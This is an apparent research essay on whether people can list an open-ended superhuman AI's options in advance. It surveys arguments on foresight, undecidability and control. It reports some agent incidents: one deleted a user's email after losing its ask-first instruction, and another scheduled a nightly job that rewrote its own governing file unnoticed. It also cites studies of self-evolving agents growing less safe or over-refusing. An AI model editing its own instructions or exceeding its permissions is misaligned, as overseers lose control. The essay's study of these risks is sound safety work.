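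Whether open-endedness implies an incomplete list depends partly on the definition. It does if the system has to keep producing new types of thing, but not if exploring a fixed space is enough. A superhuman AI working in a rich domain such as science or business would probably produce new types of thing, as people in those fields already do, but the definition from Hughes and colleagues doesn't guarantee it. In practice, Taylor adds, it can be hard even to say which variables matter in a complicated system. Someone who has missed a variable won't notice that her list omits it.

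### Unknown odds and unknown outcomes

Hughes and colleagues offer another reason to think that open-ended systems are hard to plan for. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A company that insures thousands of houses against fire faces risk, because it knows roughly how many will burn each year. An investor in an entirely new technology faces uncertainty, because there is no past record from which to estimate the odds. Hughes and colleagues write, "somewhat imprecisely" by their own account, that an open-ended system puts a learning observer in a state of Knightian uncertainty.

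Not knowing the odds is different from not knowing the possible outcomes, and only the latter makes an advance list impossible. Suppose you draw a ball from an urn that contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. You have no good basis for a probability, but you can still list both outcomes and prepare for each. If you instead reach into a bag that might contain anything, you can't list the outcomes or prepare for each one.

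The two conditions in the definition don't guarantee even the milder uncertainty of the urn. The forecaster in the town knows the exact odds for every future day, and the slow observer of the coin also has exact odds, although they are wrong. Hughes and colleagues may well be right that the most important open-ended systems, such as science, are like the bag. But if so, that is because science operates in a rich domain and keeps adding new types of thing to it.

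### Who writes the list?

Whether a list is possible also depends on how much its author knows. At the extreme, AlphaZero is never novel to an oracle that knows perfect play in Go. Hughes and colleagues suppose that this oracle tries to predict only how often each version of AlphaZero would beat it.

The example depends on what the oracle is trying to predict. If it tried to predict AlphaZero's individual moves, knowing the best move wouldn't always help, because AlphaZero makes mistakes and several moves may be equally good. But the oracle doesn't need to know which moves are coming, because it has a good reply to all of them. Similarly, someone who knows how never to lose at tic-tac-toe doesn't need a list of her opponent's tricks.

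People facing a superhuman AI in a rich domain are in a much worse position, and they may not recognize a dangerous option even when they see it. Arbital gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't see from a sketch of an air conditioner why it would work, because they didn't know the necessary physics. Even if the sketch were on their list of options, they would not prepare for it.

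One solution is to ask the AI to write the list, since it may know its own plans and understand the physics. Whether it could depends on how far ahead a superintelligence can predict. Kenneth Stanley, who helped develop novelty search and the idea of stepping stones, debated this with Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast, *Doom Debates*. Stanley used to lead the open-endedness team at OpenAI and now leads similar work at Lila Sciences, which is pursuing "scientific superintelligence", according to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*.

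Stanley expects a superintelligence to be open-ended, because he sees creativity as the most distinctive feature of human intelligence. But he doesn't expect it to foresee future technology much better than people do. He thinks its hypotheses would be better than ours, but it would still have to test them, because nobody can learn how the universe works without experiments. It could see where a line of research was leading only when it was already close to the result.

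Stanley gives the example of trying to build a computer in 1844, about a century before the early electronic computer ENIAC. He argues that a project aimed directly at this goal would have failed. ENIAC needed vacuum tubes, which came from people who were exploring electricity out of curiosity and weren't thinking about computers.

Shapira replied that this shows only how limited people in 1844 were. He argued that with enough intelligence, one could work out what a computer needs and build one directly. He thinks a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped vacuum tubes and developed a modern electronic computer on its first try.

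The history of computing partly supports Shapira. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer by 1844, though he never finished building it. In 1941 Konrad Zuse completed a working programmable computer made from electromagnetic relays, which date from the 1830s. So computers could be built without vacuum tubes, and someone with unusual foresight might have built one much earlier.

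But Shapira's claim about modern electronics is much stronger. Today's chips depend on the behavior of electrons in extremely pure silicon, and nobody discovered the electron until 1897. A superintelligence in the early 1800s could have thought of many theories of matter that fit the available measurements, but would have needed new measurements to find out which was true. It might have needed far fewer experiments than people did, but it is hard to believe it would have needed none.

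The evidence from 2026 also points to something in between. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose its experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, but it still had to run them. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 look more like what Shapira has in mind. But mathematicians can often settle a question by thinking alone, which Stanley says is impossible for technology.

If Stanley is right, nobody, including the AI, can list its options very far ahead. The AI would reach a dangerous technology through a series of steps, and people who watched and understood those steps could see the danger at about the same time as the AI. Stanley doesn't conclude that open-ended AI is safe, and he tentatively suggested that people should have to approve its largest decisions. For example, an AI would need approval before spending half of all available resources on a particle accelerator. This rule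 requires people to list only one kind of outcome in advance, an enormous use of resources, and they can apply it without predicting what the accelerator will discover.

If Shapira is right, an advance list could exist, but only the AI could write it. People would have to trust the AI to leave nothing out, and they might not understand some of the entries, just as people in the 11th century would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner. An AI with that much foresight could also plan many steps ahead of anyone watching it. That would be worse for the people guarding against it than a future that nobody, including the AI, could foresee.

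## Is an advance list impossible in principle?

Stanley and Shapira disagree about how far ahead a superintelligence could see, but both treat foresight as a matter of degree. Other researchers have argued that some limits on foresight are absolute. Their arguments include a theorem about open-ended systems, a short proof about predicting a smarter mind, and an argument that starts from the example of a screwdriver. Each contains some truth, but none rules out a list that would help people decide what to guard against.

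### The undecidability theorem

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved that a computable system can be strongly open-ended only if its adaptation is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine in every case when the system is well adapted to its environment.

A computable system starts from a known state and follows a fixed rule that a computer can carry out, with nothing left to chance:

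M_t = S(M_0, t)

M_0 is the starting state, S is the rule and M_t is the state after t steps. The descriptive complexity of a state, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because a program that prints it can't be much shorter than the record itself.

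In a computable system, complexity can grow only very slowly:

K(M_t) ≤ K(S) + K(M_0) + K(t) + c

This is because a program that contains the rule, the starting state and the number of steps can run the system and print the result. The constant c covers the instructions for doing so. Suppose the rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and the starting state takes 1,000. The number one million takes about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. So after a million steps, the state's complexity is at most about 11,020 bits plus c, even if the full state would fill a hard drive. After a billion steps, the limit is only about ten bits higher.

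A short description doesn't guarantee a quick prediction, though, because finding out what it produces may require running all billion steps. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues add that one second in a real system might correspond to an enormous number of steps in the model.

A system is strongly open-ended if the complexity of its states keeps reaching new highs and never falls far below them. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues use measures of complexity that treat random noise as simple, because descriptive complexity would give noise the highest scores. One of these measures, sophistication, splits a short description of a state into its pattern and its arbitrary details, and counts only the pattern. A screen full of television noise has low sophistication because its pattern is just "random dots" and everything else is detail.

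They also define a state as adapted if a short program can work out the relevant facts about the environment from it. For example, an animal that has to find food on a grid is adapted if its DNA, together with a short set of rules for using it, leads to the square with the food.

In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a program could list, one after another, the times at which the system is adapted.
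2. Anyone could then describe the thousandth adapted state by saying "find the thousandth time on the list and run the system until then". The same instructions would describe every other adapted state, with only the position on the list changed.
3. Infinitely many positions are numbers without any pattern, like a series of coin tosses. For these, the number is all arbitrary detail, so the only pattern in the description is in the fixed instructions.
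4. The sophistication of the adapted states would therefore keep falling back to about the same low level, however long the system ran.
5. The adapted states of a strongly open-ended system don't fall back like this, so no such program can exist.

The same reasoning shows that even a program that is allowed to miss some adapted states can correctly identify only a finite number of them.

### What the theorem leaves open

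The theorem still allows the system's states to be listed. Anyone can calculate the state after any number of steps by running the system, and with a faster copy they can do so before the original gets there. But no procedure can mark all the adapted states. This matters because an advance list has to be useful as well as complete.

But the difficulty arises only in the long run. The first million steps contain a definite set of adapted states, and the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from finding them. The theorem also assumes that the system has infinitely many possible states. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved it for three measures of complexity and only conjecture that it holds for other suitable ones. They note that a known method for generating complex strings seems to conflict with the conjecture.

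The theorem may also apply to fewer systems than it appears to. Suppose an ordinary program runs in an environment that a computer can simulate. An observer could test a state for adaptation by running every sufficiently short program on it, a little at a time, until one of them produced the right facts about the environment. If she did this for more and more states, she would keep finding adapted ones forever. But by the theorem, no procedure can do this for a strongly open-ended system. So it seems that no ordinary program in such an environment is strongly open-ended, at least if "sufficiently short" means the same thing throughout.

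The example from Hernández-Orozco and colleagues fits this conclusion. Their system depends on the busy beaver function, which gives the longest any program of a given length can run before it stops. No computer can calculate that function in general.

So the theorem gives little reason to expect that a superhuman AI on an ordinary computer would be undecidable in this way. The definition from Hughes and colleagues doesn't change this, because it doesn't require strong open-endedness. The biased coin is open-ended to a slow observer, but it never produces anything more complex than heads or tails. Surprising large-scale behavior doesn't require undecidability either. Gershenson (2022), in *Emergence in artificial life*, accepts the theorem as a result about open-ended evolution but says that its conditions are not necessary for emergence in his broader sense, which is information present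 at one scale and not at another.

### Systems that run out of states

Real computers have finite memory, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Adams, Zenil and colleagues studied finite systems in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016). Their examples are rows of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. A rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors, and there are 256 such rules.

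A row of w cells has 2^w possible states. If the rule never changes and nothing interferes, the row must return to an earlier state within 2^w steps and then repeat the same states forever. A row of seven cells has only 128 states, so anyone could write down everything it will ever do. But a row of 300 cells has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For anything as large as a computer's memory, knowing that the system will eventually repeat is of no practical use.

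Since an isolated finite system always repeats, Adams and colleagues apply the term "open-ended" only to part of a larger system. The part qualifies if its states or its rule go on for more than 2^w steps without repeating, and if it follows a path that no isolated row of the same size could follow under a fixed rule. They let the rule change over time in different ways and counted how many of the sampled runs qualified:

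| What changes the row's rule | 3 cells | 7 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| The row's own state and rule, together with an environment of the same size | 0.02% | 1.06% |
| The environment alone | 42.47% | 0.7% |
| Chance | 7.42% | 0.00047% |

Adams and colleagues favor rules that depend partly on the row's own state, because open-ended runs did not become steadily rarer as the rows got longer. Open-ended runs were also more common in larger environments. With an environment two and a half times as long as the row, 5.34% of the seven-cell runs were open-ended. But the rows were tiny and the results varied widely. Only 0.03% of six-cell runs were open-ended when the environment was the same size.

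A seven-cell row that qualifies still stays within the same 128 states, but it goes through them in an order that an isolated row could not. Even that order can be listed if chance plays no part. The row, its current rule and an environment of seven cells together have only about four million combinations, so a laptop could run the whole system until it repeated.

An AI connected to the internet is much more like a row with an environment than an isolated one. Its actions depend on what people and other programs do, so even someone who knew everything about the AI would need to know a great deal about the world to predict its next action.

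### Predicting a smarter mind

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a much shorter proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of such a system, even if they know its ultimate goals.

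Arbital's example of Deep Blue uses the same reasoning, which is plausible for chess. But it concerns which option a system chooses, not which options it has. For example, someone who reads a restaurant's menu knows everything a customer can order without knowing what he will order.

Yampolskiy blurs this distinction by treating "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for unpredictability. In the Arbital passages he quotes, the term instead describes an AI that can win with options people didn't imagine. That would be a serious problem for an advance list. But his proof adds nothing to the arguments he quotes for uncontainability, which are that some domains are rich and partly unknown, and that people in the 10th century could not have contained the 20th century.

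Even as a claim about choices, the proof shows at most that a person can't predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. She can still predict many of them, possibly including the most important, without being as intelligent as the system. If a chess position has only one legal move, a beginner knows what the best player in the world will do. A child can often predict that her father won't let her stay up late, without being as wise as he is or knowing his reasons.

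The proof also leaves out time. With unlimited time and paper, a person could work through an AI's program by hand and predict its next decision exactly. But we would hardly call her as intelligent as the AI if she needed a million years to reach a decision the AI made in a second. If intelligence includes speed, she can predict the AI without being as intelligent, and the contradiction disappears.

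Her prediction would come far too late to be useful, but developers can get one sooner by running a copy of the AI in the same situation, with the same random numbers, and seeing what it decides before the original acts. Yampolskiy could reply that the copy is doing the predicting, and that it is as intelligent as the original. The proof could then stand as a claim about unaided people, but the developers would still have seen the decision in time. In practice, real situations seldom match a test exactly, and developers learn nothing from a copy about situations that nobody has tried.

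Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which bears more directly on lists. It implies that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will produce a particular output. So no method can determine, for every program, exactly which outputs belong on its list. But engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they designed it to make the proof easy. For example, they might prove that the program in a simple thermostat can only turn the heating on or off.

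People don't need to know which option a system will choose if all of its options are harmless. An ordinary player can't predict AlphaGo's moves, for example, but none of them can harm her outside the game. Yampolskiy's proof therefore doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". He may still be right about AI that acts in the world, but if so, it is because its options are so hard to limit. He also accepts that people can do better than chance at predicting a superintelligence, and that its results are often easier to predict than the steps it takes to reach them.

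### The uses of a screwdriver

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argues in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, find a new one. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a can of paint, stab an attacker or wedge a door open. Someone could also tie it to a stick to spear fish, or rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Kauffman's reasons are that the number of uses is indefinite and that the uses, unlike whole numbers, have no natural order.

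Kauffman thinks evolution works the same way. Part of a bacterium may turn out to be useful for a new purpose, and natural selection may then preserve it. Each new use changes what can evolve next, so in his view nobody can state the possibilities beforehand.

*A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (Kauffman, 2014) calls the number of uses infinite. But *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) calls it only indefinite, meaning that nobody can know the uses in advance, whether or not there are infinitely many.

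Roli and colleagues develop the argument with the example of an engine block. Besides powering a car, it can be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. None of these uses follows from the others. Someone who knows that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper can't infer from this that its corners are hard and sharp enough to crack a coconut.

They argue that an algorithm has to work with categories and rules that somebody gave it, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine them in a vast number of ways, as a child can combine LEGO bricks. But it can't do the equivalent of cutting up the bricks and taping the pieces together, which would create parts that no list of bricks includes. People and other organisms can, because they have goals of their own, and a goal can make a previously irrelevant property of an object matter.

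They apply this to a robot that has to open coconuts and has only an engine block to help it. Moving at random, the robot might bump into the block and discover that it is hard and sharp. But it would have no reason to treat this as more important than anything else it discovered. If the task took several steps, the robot couldn't tell whether it was getting closer, so it could succeed only by chance.

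This is partly convincing. Nobody has listed everything people could do with a screwdriver, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing so. Listing every way an AI could affect the world would be much harder.

But the conclusion about algorithms doesn't follow, because a program can list things that have no natural order. It can put the items on a shopping list in alphabetical order, for example. Every use that someone could describe in English is a string of characters, so the string-printing machine would eventually print it. The difficult part is telling the uses that work from the nonsense. And if "indefinite" means that nobody can know the uses in advance, the premise already contains much of the conclusion.

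A program can also test a use that it can't deduce. It could suggest things to do with an engine block, try them with a robot arm or in a simulation, and keep the ones that work. Roli and colleagues are right that it might have no sign of progress along the way. A search without one may take a long time, but it can still succeed, as novelty search did with the walking robots.

### If no algorithm can be open-ended

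Roli and colleagues conclude that ordinary computers can't achieve artificial general intelligence, and that no algorithm can produce truly open-ended evolution. Their example is Avida, an early artificial world whose digital creatures evolved into parasites and predators but could feed only on what the programmers had set up as possible food. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, goes further and calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth".

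This is incompatible with the definitional claim and the hope of building superhuman AI on computers. The following statements can't all be true:

- Any superhuman AI must be open-ended.
- No algorithm can be open-ended.
- An algorithm could be a superhuman AI.

Hughes and colleagues have to hold that an algorithm can be open-ended. Jaeger holds that it can't, and denies that an algorithm could be superhuman. Someone who thinks a frozen oracle could be superhuman can accept that an algorithm could be superhuman without being open-ended, and deny that superhuman AI must be open-ended.

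The construction claim, that only an open-ended process can build a superhuman AI, leads to a similar conflict. If the claim is true and no algorithm is open-ended, then no algorithm can build such an AI alone. But Roli and colleagues think that people can be open-ended, so a process that includes human researchers might be too. Their argument would then count against Clune's AI-generating algorithms but not against a laboratory of human researchers.

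Much of the conflict comes from using "open-ended" in two senses. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its artifacts keep surprising an observer who can learn from them. Roli and colleagues require it to go beyond the possibilities that its rules define. They argue that a chess program's moves follow from its rules even when they surprise people, however hard they are to foresee. To rule out superhuman AI, Roli and colleagues would have to show that it needs open-endedness in this more demanding sense. An AI without it could perhaps still prove theorems and design medicines better than any human.

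Jaeger partly concedes this, accepting that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. But he says that they only mimic intelligence, because they don't set their own goals or cope with poorly defined problems. Yet a computer that outdid people at virtually every task would be just as dangerous if it were only mimicking intelligence. Roli and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it may be impossible to distinguish sophisticated mimicry from real agency by experiment. They answer that their theory explains more about living things. That may be a good reason for biologists to adopt the theory, but it doesn't identify any task that a machine would fail.

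Roli and colleagues also need to explain what organisms have that machines lack. One of their answers is that an AI's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does arises from its own history. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objected that language models do have such a history, in the weights they learned during training and the text in their context. Roli and colleagues would probably reply that a living thing also builds and maintains itself. That is a real difference, but it is unclear why something must maintain itself to find a new use for an engine block.

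If Roli and colleagues are right, an AI's options should be easier to list than a person's. An algorithm could only recombine what its designers and training gave it, so its options would be well defined in principle, though perhaps far too many to write out. Even a complete list would leave out the uses people found for the AI's products, since they could keep finding new ones.

### What AI has discovered since 2022

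Roli and colleagues published their argument ten months before ChatGPT came out, and some early tests of language models seemed to support it. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) reports that models such as GPT-3 were almost as good as people at spotting superficial similarities between objects. They did worse at choosing an unlikely object that would do a given job. For example, someone without a hammer can drive in a nail with a saucepan, although a screwdriver has more in common with a hammer.

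Later systems came closer to Roli and colleagues' robot. In *RAIL* (2024), a person names a use in ordinary language, and language models work out what it requires. The system then runs a simulation to test whether an object it hasn't encountered would work and how to position it. So a robot doesn't need a ready-made rule for every use. But a person still suggests the use, a step Roli and colleagues think algorithms can't take.

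Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, had a language model suggest the uses as well. GPT-5.2 divided 3,816 household objects into parts, described the parts and listed what each could do, producing 157,427 uses, or about 41 per object. Some are ordinary and others are for emergencies, such as using a full vacuum-cleaner bag as a cushion.

Qian and colleagues then turned the list into about 14,000 puzzles and gave them to ten models. On average, the models chose the intended object in 51% of the puzzles, but both the right object and the right part in only 19%. They did worse when the use was less common. Strong reasoning didn't guarantee success. GPT-5.2 found the right object and part in 18% of the puzzles, while Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, did so in 26%.

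These results are mixed for Kauffman's argument. An algorithm wrote a long list of uses, many of them unconventional, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that algorithms can't deal with uses at all. But the list isn't complete, and we can't easily tell how many of its entries were new to humanity. The models also struggled to find unusual uses when a puzzle required them. Their scores may be too low, because each puzzle has one official answer and any other working solution would be marked wrong. All ten models are older than the leading systems of late 2026.

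Mathematics is a clearer test, because Roli and colleagues chose it as an example. They cite Andrew Wiles's description of his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around a series of dark rooms until he found the light switch in each, and write that an insight like this "is not algorithmic". But AI systems have since produced proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and an expert described the construction in the Unique Games proof as completely new. Since these systems are algorithms, either an algorithm can have such an insight or a proof of this kind doesn't require one.

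A defender of the argument could reply that a program that proves a theorem never leaves the space its rules define, because every theorem follows from the axioms. But Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't leave that space either, so a defender who makes this reply can no longer use mathematics as an example of something that only organisms can do.

Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026) returned to the subject in July with *Artificial intelligence: unpredictable or unprestatable?* They acknowledge that no one can fully predict what AI produces, and that people sometimes find it novel and creative. But they distinguish "unpredictable" from "unprestatable", which means impossible to state beforehand, and say that actual creativity can also be transformative and inventive.

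The distinction is useful, and close to the difference between not knowing which option a system will choose and not knowing what its options are. But it makes the claim about algorithms hard to test. Whenever an AI invents something nobody foresaw, a critic can say afterward that the possibility was implicit in its training. Roli and colleagues had already said something similar in 2022 about programs that discover unexpected patterns in data. A critic could say the same about a human inventor, whose ideas were presumably implicit in her genes, her education and the laws of physics. The discoveries since 2022 make it much harder to argue that AI needs goals of its own to discover things, though they don't prove that it has such goals.

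### Lists that are coarse, partial or revised

The undecidability theorem, Yampolskiy's proof and Kauffman's argument all concern complete or exact knowledge, which people seldom need. An airport security officer doesn't have to know every use of a screwdriver to ban long, pointed pieces of metal. She only has to know that someone could stab a passenger with one. Her list is partial, because it includes only the dangerous uses she knows about, and coarse, because it treats many different objects alike. It could miss a dangerous use of something that looks harmless.

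People can sometimes predict a system's overall behavior even when they can't predict its individual steps. Yampolskiy cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes whose exact course nobody can work out without running every step. For some of these processes, they found simpler rules that reproduce the large-scale behavior and leave out the small details. This doesn't guarantee that a similar shortcut exists for any particular AI.

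People can also revise a list. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) defines open-endedness in a way that makes this explicit. If P_t is the set of possibilities that an observer considers at time t, the observer's situation is open-ended if

P_{t+1} \ P_t ≠ ∅

This means that the next list contains something the current one doesn't. The definition rules out a list that never changes, but not one that the observer updates as each new possibility comes within reach. Kauffman calls the possibilities one step away from the present the "adjacent possible".

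Roli and colleagues also write that people can always extend a formal model to include a behavior it left out, but will never finish doing so. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that the usual rules of arithmetic leave some true statements about numbers unprovable. Mathematicians still use those rules because the exceptions rarely matter in practice.

A statement that can't be proved from the rules of arithmetic does no harm while mathematicians decide what to do about it, but an AI might use a new option before anyone has added it to the list. Revising the list protects people only if they can do so, and act on the changes, faster than the AI can do damage.

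## What can be said in advance about a system that keeps producing new things?

Sheth and colleagues argue that people will struggle to keep any list of an open-ended system's failures up to date, because producing things people don't expect is part of what makes the system open-ended. Developers therefore have to keep checking it for as long as it runs, rather than testing it once and releasing it as safe.

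### When a safety certificate expires

Sheth and colleagues define safety in terms of expected harm. Let h(A) be the harm that artifact A would do, and let M_t be what an observer has learned from the first t artifacts. Her estimate of the risk from a later artifact, A_t′, is

R_t(A_t′) = E[h(A_t′) | M_t]

The artifact is acceptably safe at time t if this estimate is no higher than some threshold ε. A safety certificate fails if one future artifact is within the threshold but an even later one, A_t*, is not:

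R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε, for some t < t′ < t*

Suppose an AI designs a new cleaning product every week, and a regulator accepts up to 5 injuries per million users. After seeing the first product, she expects 1 injury per million from the second and 8 from the thirtieth. If she certified the AI because its second product looked safe, the certificate would also cover the thirtieth, which she expects to exceed her limit.

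But both estimates in this condition come from the same moment. The regulator already expects the thirtieth product to be too dangerous, so she can ban it today. It would be worse if a product looked safe now and turned out not to be. Suppose she expects 1 injury per million from the thirtieth product today, but will expect 50 once she has seen the first 29. We could write this as

R_t(A_t*) ≤ ε and R_s(A_t*) > ε, for some t < s < t*

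Sheth and colleagues do warn that people can't easily foresee how safe later artifacts will be, but their condition doesn't express it.

Even a careful regulator can end up in this position. If there is a 1-in-50 chance that her estimate will rise to 50 injuries per million, and otherwise it will fall to zero, then the correct estimate today is 1 per million. That is below the threshold, even though one of the possible estimates is ten times above it. For irreversible harms, limiting the chance of disaster would be more useful than limiting average harm.

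### Harder to predict, or more dangerous?

The novelty condition guarantees that there will always be later artifacts that are harder to predict, so Sheth and colleagues conclude that people have a limited ability to anticipate harmful outcomes.

However, the novelty condition doesn't imply that later artifacts do more harm. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, but none of the orders is dangerous. An AI that composed stranger and stranger lullabies could keep getting harder to predict without hurting anyone. Predictable systems can also be dangerous, as a hacking AI that used the same few tricks every day would be.

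The argument needs another premise to get from novelty to danger. One candidate is that a significant share of what the system might produce would do serious harm, and that people could prevent that harm only by predicting it. Sheth and colleagues accept something similar about alignment, which is whether a system's behavior fits human values, when they write that a failure of alignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone".

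The extra premise is plausible for a system that designs molecules or searches for software flaws, but not for one that writes lullabies. Some evidence also suggests that agents become less safe as they learn. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) followed agents through up to 800 steps of learning from their own experience. The agents became less safe even when the experience was harmless, mainly because they were learning to carry out tasks. Experience of refusing requests made them safer but also led them to refuse too much. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) warns that an agent can create new risks by changing itself, even if nobody attacks it.

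These findings support the premise about harm, but the agents became less safe because they carried out tasks too readily, not because their actions were new to people. If safety declines as consistently as the 2026 experiments suggest, developers can predict the decline.

One of Sheth and colleagues' own examples has a similar problem. An agent running on OpenClaw, a popular program for AI agents, had instructions to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, it lost that instruction and began deleting messages. Nobody foresaw how the instruction would be lost, but anyone listing what could go wrong with an email agent would include deleted email. The user had evidently thought of something like it, since the agent had instructions to ask first.

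In another of their examples, which fits better, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior. People noticed the change only two weeks later. A list of what the agent might do would have become less accurate every night.

### Controlling a process instead of a product

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman explain why open-ended search may be hard to control. Someone training an image classifier can reward it for classifying images correctly, but the designer of an open-ended search sets up conditions that might eventually lead to what they want. What the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents try to do may therefore differ.

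Ecoffet and colleagues ask what would have happened if someone had started evolution in the hope of producing beneficial intelligence. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, and it produced people who want food and sex but sometimes use birth control. They don't regard this as just a failure, because much of what people value comes from pursuing something other than reproduction. But the example shows that a system's starting conditions may reveal little about what the beings it produces will want.

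Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to someone who regulates an economy or funds research. A society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything would probably discover more, including better weapons, than one where a central agency assigns their projects and restricts what they can tell each other. The controlled society might avoid some dangerous discoveries but would miss many useful ones. They don't know how to get most of the benefits with little of the risk, and they offer few confident recommendations.

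Evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can control such a system. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and researchers bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. One difference is that the fox breeders could examine every generation and choose which animals would breed, whereas nobody could take back the toads. This suggests people can sometimes control a process they can't predict, as long as they can inspect its products before releasing them.

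Ecoffet and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help show how much can be listed in advance. Researchers would run an open-ended search for a while, copy it several times, and let each copy continue with different random numbers. If the copies kept producing the same kinds of things, people could list those kinds even if they couldn't predict the details. If the copies diverged widely, a list based on one run would be of little use for predicting another.

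Such an experiment can't rule out a sudden change. In 2019 Clune warned that the first success of an AI-generating algorithm might come as a jump nobody anticipated. Researchers might try many combinations of ingredients without interesting results, then try a slightly different one with the same computing power and set off a runaway process. He imagined a scientist starting an experiment, going to sleep, and waking up to find that it had created sentient life. Clune thought this unlikely soon and expected to see signs of progress first. But he considered a large jump possible, and thought the scientist might not recognize the key ingredients until afterward.

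Language models haven't yet made a jump like the one Clune described, but their progress hasn't been steady either. Anyone extrapolating OpenAI's pretraining results from 2022 to early 2026 would have badly underestimated the progress that followed.

### Kinds of harm and limits on what is possible

People can list kinds of harm without knowing what will cause them, because the kinds depend mostly on what people need. Someone in 1800 could have written that future machines might kill people, ruin their livelihoods or expose their secrets. That list would have covered much of the harm done since by cars, nuclear weapons and computers, though its author could not have imagined any of them.

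A government can't use a list this broad to decide which machines to restrict. But some precautions protect against a kind of harm whatever its cause. For example, a company that keeps backups in a separate place can recover its files after a fire, an employee's mistake or an attack by an AI. Spare hospital beds help after an earthquake or during an epidemic.

We can also say in advance what a system can't do. The laws of physics provide the most reliable limits. No AI can send a message faster than light or get more energy from a fuel than the fuel contains. But these limits are very loose, because nearly everything people fear from AI is physically possible.

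Limits on resources and access are tighter. A program can't use more electricity than its data center receives, and an agent without access to a bank account can't empty it. But a limit on access holds only while the barrier enforcing it works, and an intelligent system may find a way around that barrier that nobody considered, just as nobody expected an evolved circuit to work as a radio.

Sheth and colleagues suggest that developers could also limit the search itself, either by keeping it close to behavior they already know is safe or by restricting how complex each artifact can be and how much it can differ from the last. For example, an AI that designs medicines might change only one part of a known drug at a time. Its output would be easier to anticipate, but it could miss medicines that require changing several parts at once. A small change can also make a safe drug poisonous, so developers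 would need a measure of similarity that takes safety into account.

### How many new things, if not which ones

People can sometimes forecast how fast new things will appear without knowing what they will be. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, proposed a simple model based on Kauffman's "adjacent possible", the possibilities one step away from the present. The model uses an urn of colored balls. The balls in the urn represent what could happen next, and the sequence of balls drawn represents what has happened so far.

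At each step, someone draws a ball at random, writes down its color and returns it with ρ extra balls of the same color. The extra balls make a familiar color more likely to be drawn again. If the color has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each in a color that has never been in the urn. Drawing a color for the first time therefore makes other new colors possible, just as discovering a musician can lead to other music.

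Let D be the number of different colors drawn after t steps. In the long run, its growth depends on the balance between repetition and new possibilities:

- If ν is less than ρ, D grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ), so new colors keep appearing but become rarer.
- If ν equals ρ, D grows in proportion to t/log t, which is slightly slower than t.
- If ν is greater than ρ, D grows in proportion to t, so new colors keep arriving at a steady rate.

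Tria, Crimaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Taylor's law in innovation processes*, analyzed a more general version in which a new color can get a different number of extra copies from a familiar one. Here is an example with convenient numbers. The urn starts with four balls of different colors. A familiar color goes back with four extra copies. A new color goes back with one extra copy, plus three balls in colors that have never been in the urn. Every draw therefore adds four balls, and the chance that the next color is new is

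(4 + 2D) / (4 + 4t)

The first draw is certain to be new. The urn then contains eight balls, six of them in colors that nobody has drawn yet, so the chance of another new color is 75%. The table shows what happens later, on average over many runs:

| Draws | Different colors drawn | Standard deviation between runs | Chance that the next color is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 8 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 224 | 94 | 1.1% |
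| 1,000,000 | 2,255 | 951 | 0.11% |

In this example ν is 2 and ρ is 4, so D grows roughly as the square root of t. A hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colors. Yet nobody could have listed those colors at the start, because only four of them were in the urn.

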